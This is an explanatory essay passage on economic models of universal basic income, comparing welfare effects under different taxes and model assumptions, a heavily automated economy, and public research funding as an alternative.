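Guner, Kaygusuz and Ventura (2023), in *Rethinking the Welfare State*, use a model with single people, couples and children to find the best equal payment to replace all non-medical benefits for working-age people. The best amount is about $3,140 per person, and it still leaves the average newborn 1.3% worse off. The current system spends heavily on poor single mothers, and an equal payment spreads that money over everyone.

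Also replacing the income tax with a single flat rate raises the best payment to about $4,700, and the average newborn gains 0.2%. Guner and colleagues call this combination a negative income tax, which under a flat tax is equivalent to a basic income. The gain comes from lower tax rates on high earners, who then work more, and the larger economy can fund a larger payment.

*Universal Basic Income in an Entrepreneurial Economy* (Awal and Hashmi, 2025) uses a model that includes business owners, whose median wealth is more than eight times that of workers. People in the model can borrow only in proportion to what they own. A payment of $10,000 per adult, funded by raising income taxes by 43%, leads more people to start firms because they have something to fall back on. But interest rates rise and owners borrow less, so total business investment falls. The average person loses 6.2%, although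 workers, retirees and people without degrees gain.

The choice of tax matters here too. A yearly wealth tax of 2.2% reduces the average loss to 2.1%, while raising the consumption tax from 5% to 12.3% produces a gain of 3.7% and hardly affects capital. More people graduate from college in this model but fewer do in Daruich and Fernández's, so economists disagree even on the direction of the effect on education.

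### Why the models disagree

The tax explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Daruich and Fernández tested other assumptions by switching off parts of their own model:

| What they hold fixed | Adults when the payment starts | Future generations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6.0% | −22.3% |
| Children's skills | −5.9% | −12.6% |
| Capital and the interest rate | +2.4% | −4.2% |
| Both | +2.7% | −0.8% |

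Luduvice, Conesa and colleagues, and Guner and colleagues leave out parents' spending on their children's skills, which makes their results for future generations more favourable. Holding capital fixed is like assuming that foreigners lend whatever local savers don't. This assumption is more realistic for a small country such as Denmark than for the United States, so the same basic income might do less harm in a small open economy.

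The gain Luduvice finds also depends on assumptions about the government budget. In the main version of the model, public spending other than the payment shrinks along with the economy, which saves taxpayers money. If the government instead keeps that spending and its debt constant in dollars, the gain from the $12,000 payment falls from 3.9% to 0.4%.

These models all assume that the economy runs at full capacity, so extra consumer spending can't raise output. Nikiforos and colleagues assumed instead that spending alone determines output, and found strong growth. Neither assumption fits every year, but full capacity is the better one over several decades. *The macroeconomic effects of a UBI*, a review of such studies, recommends using a wider range of models.

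The models also take technology as given, so they leave out any effect a basic income might have on invention. As a result, a basic income in these models changes the level of output but not its growth rate once the economy has settled. A 20% fall in output spread over 40 years would reduce growth by about 0.55 percentage points a year, after which growth would return to normal.

### When machines do most of the work

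The exponents in the output formula are roughly the shares of income that capital and labour receive. If machines did most of the work, labour's share might be a tenth instead of two-thirds. The table shows how much this changes the output lost when hours or capital fall.

| Change | Effect on output if labour's share is two-thirds | Effect on output if labour's share is a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer hours | −14% | −2% |
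| 20% less capital | −7% | −18% |

Lost working hours would therefore matter little. The tax to fund a basic income would have to fall on capital or consumption, and owners of capital might invest less.

Investment could then affect the growth rate itself. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $30 a year without workers, and $10 worth of them wears out each year. If the owners consume $15 and reinvest $15, the stock of machines grows by 5% a year. Now suppose the government takes $4 a year, about 13% of output, for a basic income, and recipients spend it all on consumption.

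| How the owners pay the $4 | Growth per year | Output after 30 years, starting at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| They consume $4 less | 5% | 432 |
| They consume $2 less and invest $2 less | 3% | 243 |
| They invest $4 less | 1% | 135 |

A basic income fixed at 13% of output would be about three times as large after 30 years in the first row as in the last. Recipients would therefore benefit greatly from a tax on what owners consume rather than what they reinvest, provided owners consume enough to tax.

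There is little research on this case. Growiec and colleagues expect hardware to become the bottleneck, but they assume that households will save enough to keep output growing, and leave the effects of policy on saving to later work. They speculate that a capital tax gives owners worse incentives than universal basic capital, because owners could avoid the tax by hiding their capital or moving it abroad.

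Daruich and Fernández modelled automation more simply, as an increase in random job loss. A basic income then does less harm to current adults, who can't easily change the skills they already have, but more harm to future generations. Their 2020 draft suggested that a basic income might be useful as a transitional policy, but in the later version every generation still loses on average. Neither version describes an economy that needs few workers, so these results are weak evidence about what a basic income would do in one.

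### Spending on research instead

Governments that want faster growth can pay for it more directly by funding research. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated the return to research in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). The United States was spending about 2.7% of its output on research each year, and output per person was growing by about 1.8%. Suppose research causes all of that growth. Stopping research for one year would save 2.7% of output and leave output 1.8% lower in every later year. If people discount the future at 5% a year, that loss is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36% of a year's output, which is about $13 for each dollar saved. After allowing for delays and for the investment needed to use new ideas, Jones and Summers still found it hard to get a return below $4 per dollar spent.

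The US government spends roughly $200 billion a year on research and development. Doubling that would cost about a twentieth of the gross cost of paying everyone $1,000 a month. If each extra dollar returned $4, a year of the extra spending would be worth $800 billion, equivalent to a permanent $40 billion increase in annual output, or 0.13%. Each further year of funding would add a similar amount, so growth would be about 0.1 percentage points higher for as long as the funding lasted. The gain could be smaller, because some of the money from a sudden doubling would go to higher salaries for existing scientists.

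Daniela Blei, writing in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* about Daruich and Fernández's results, thinks that spending on high-quality early education, or cash for selected groups, would be more likely to reduce inequality than a basic income. She quotes Ventura, one of Guner's co-authors, as saying that recent models show a basic income to be "generically a bad idea". Ventura's own flat-tax result is a small exception.

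Spending on research and nursery schools is better than a basic income at raising growth, but it would not give displaced workers an income, and research might speed up the automation that displaced them. A basic income is better at sharing out what the economy already produces. A government worried about both growth and distribution would need to fund both kinds of policy, and could afford more research if it kept the basic income small.
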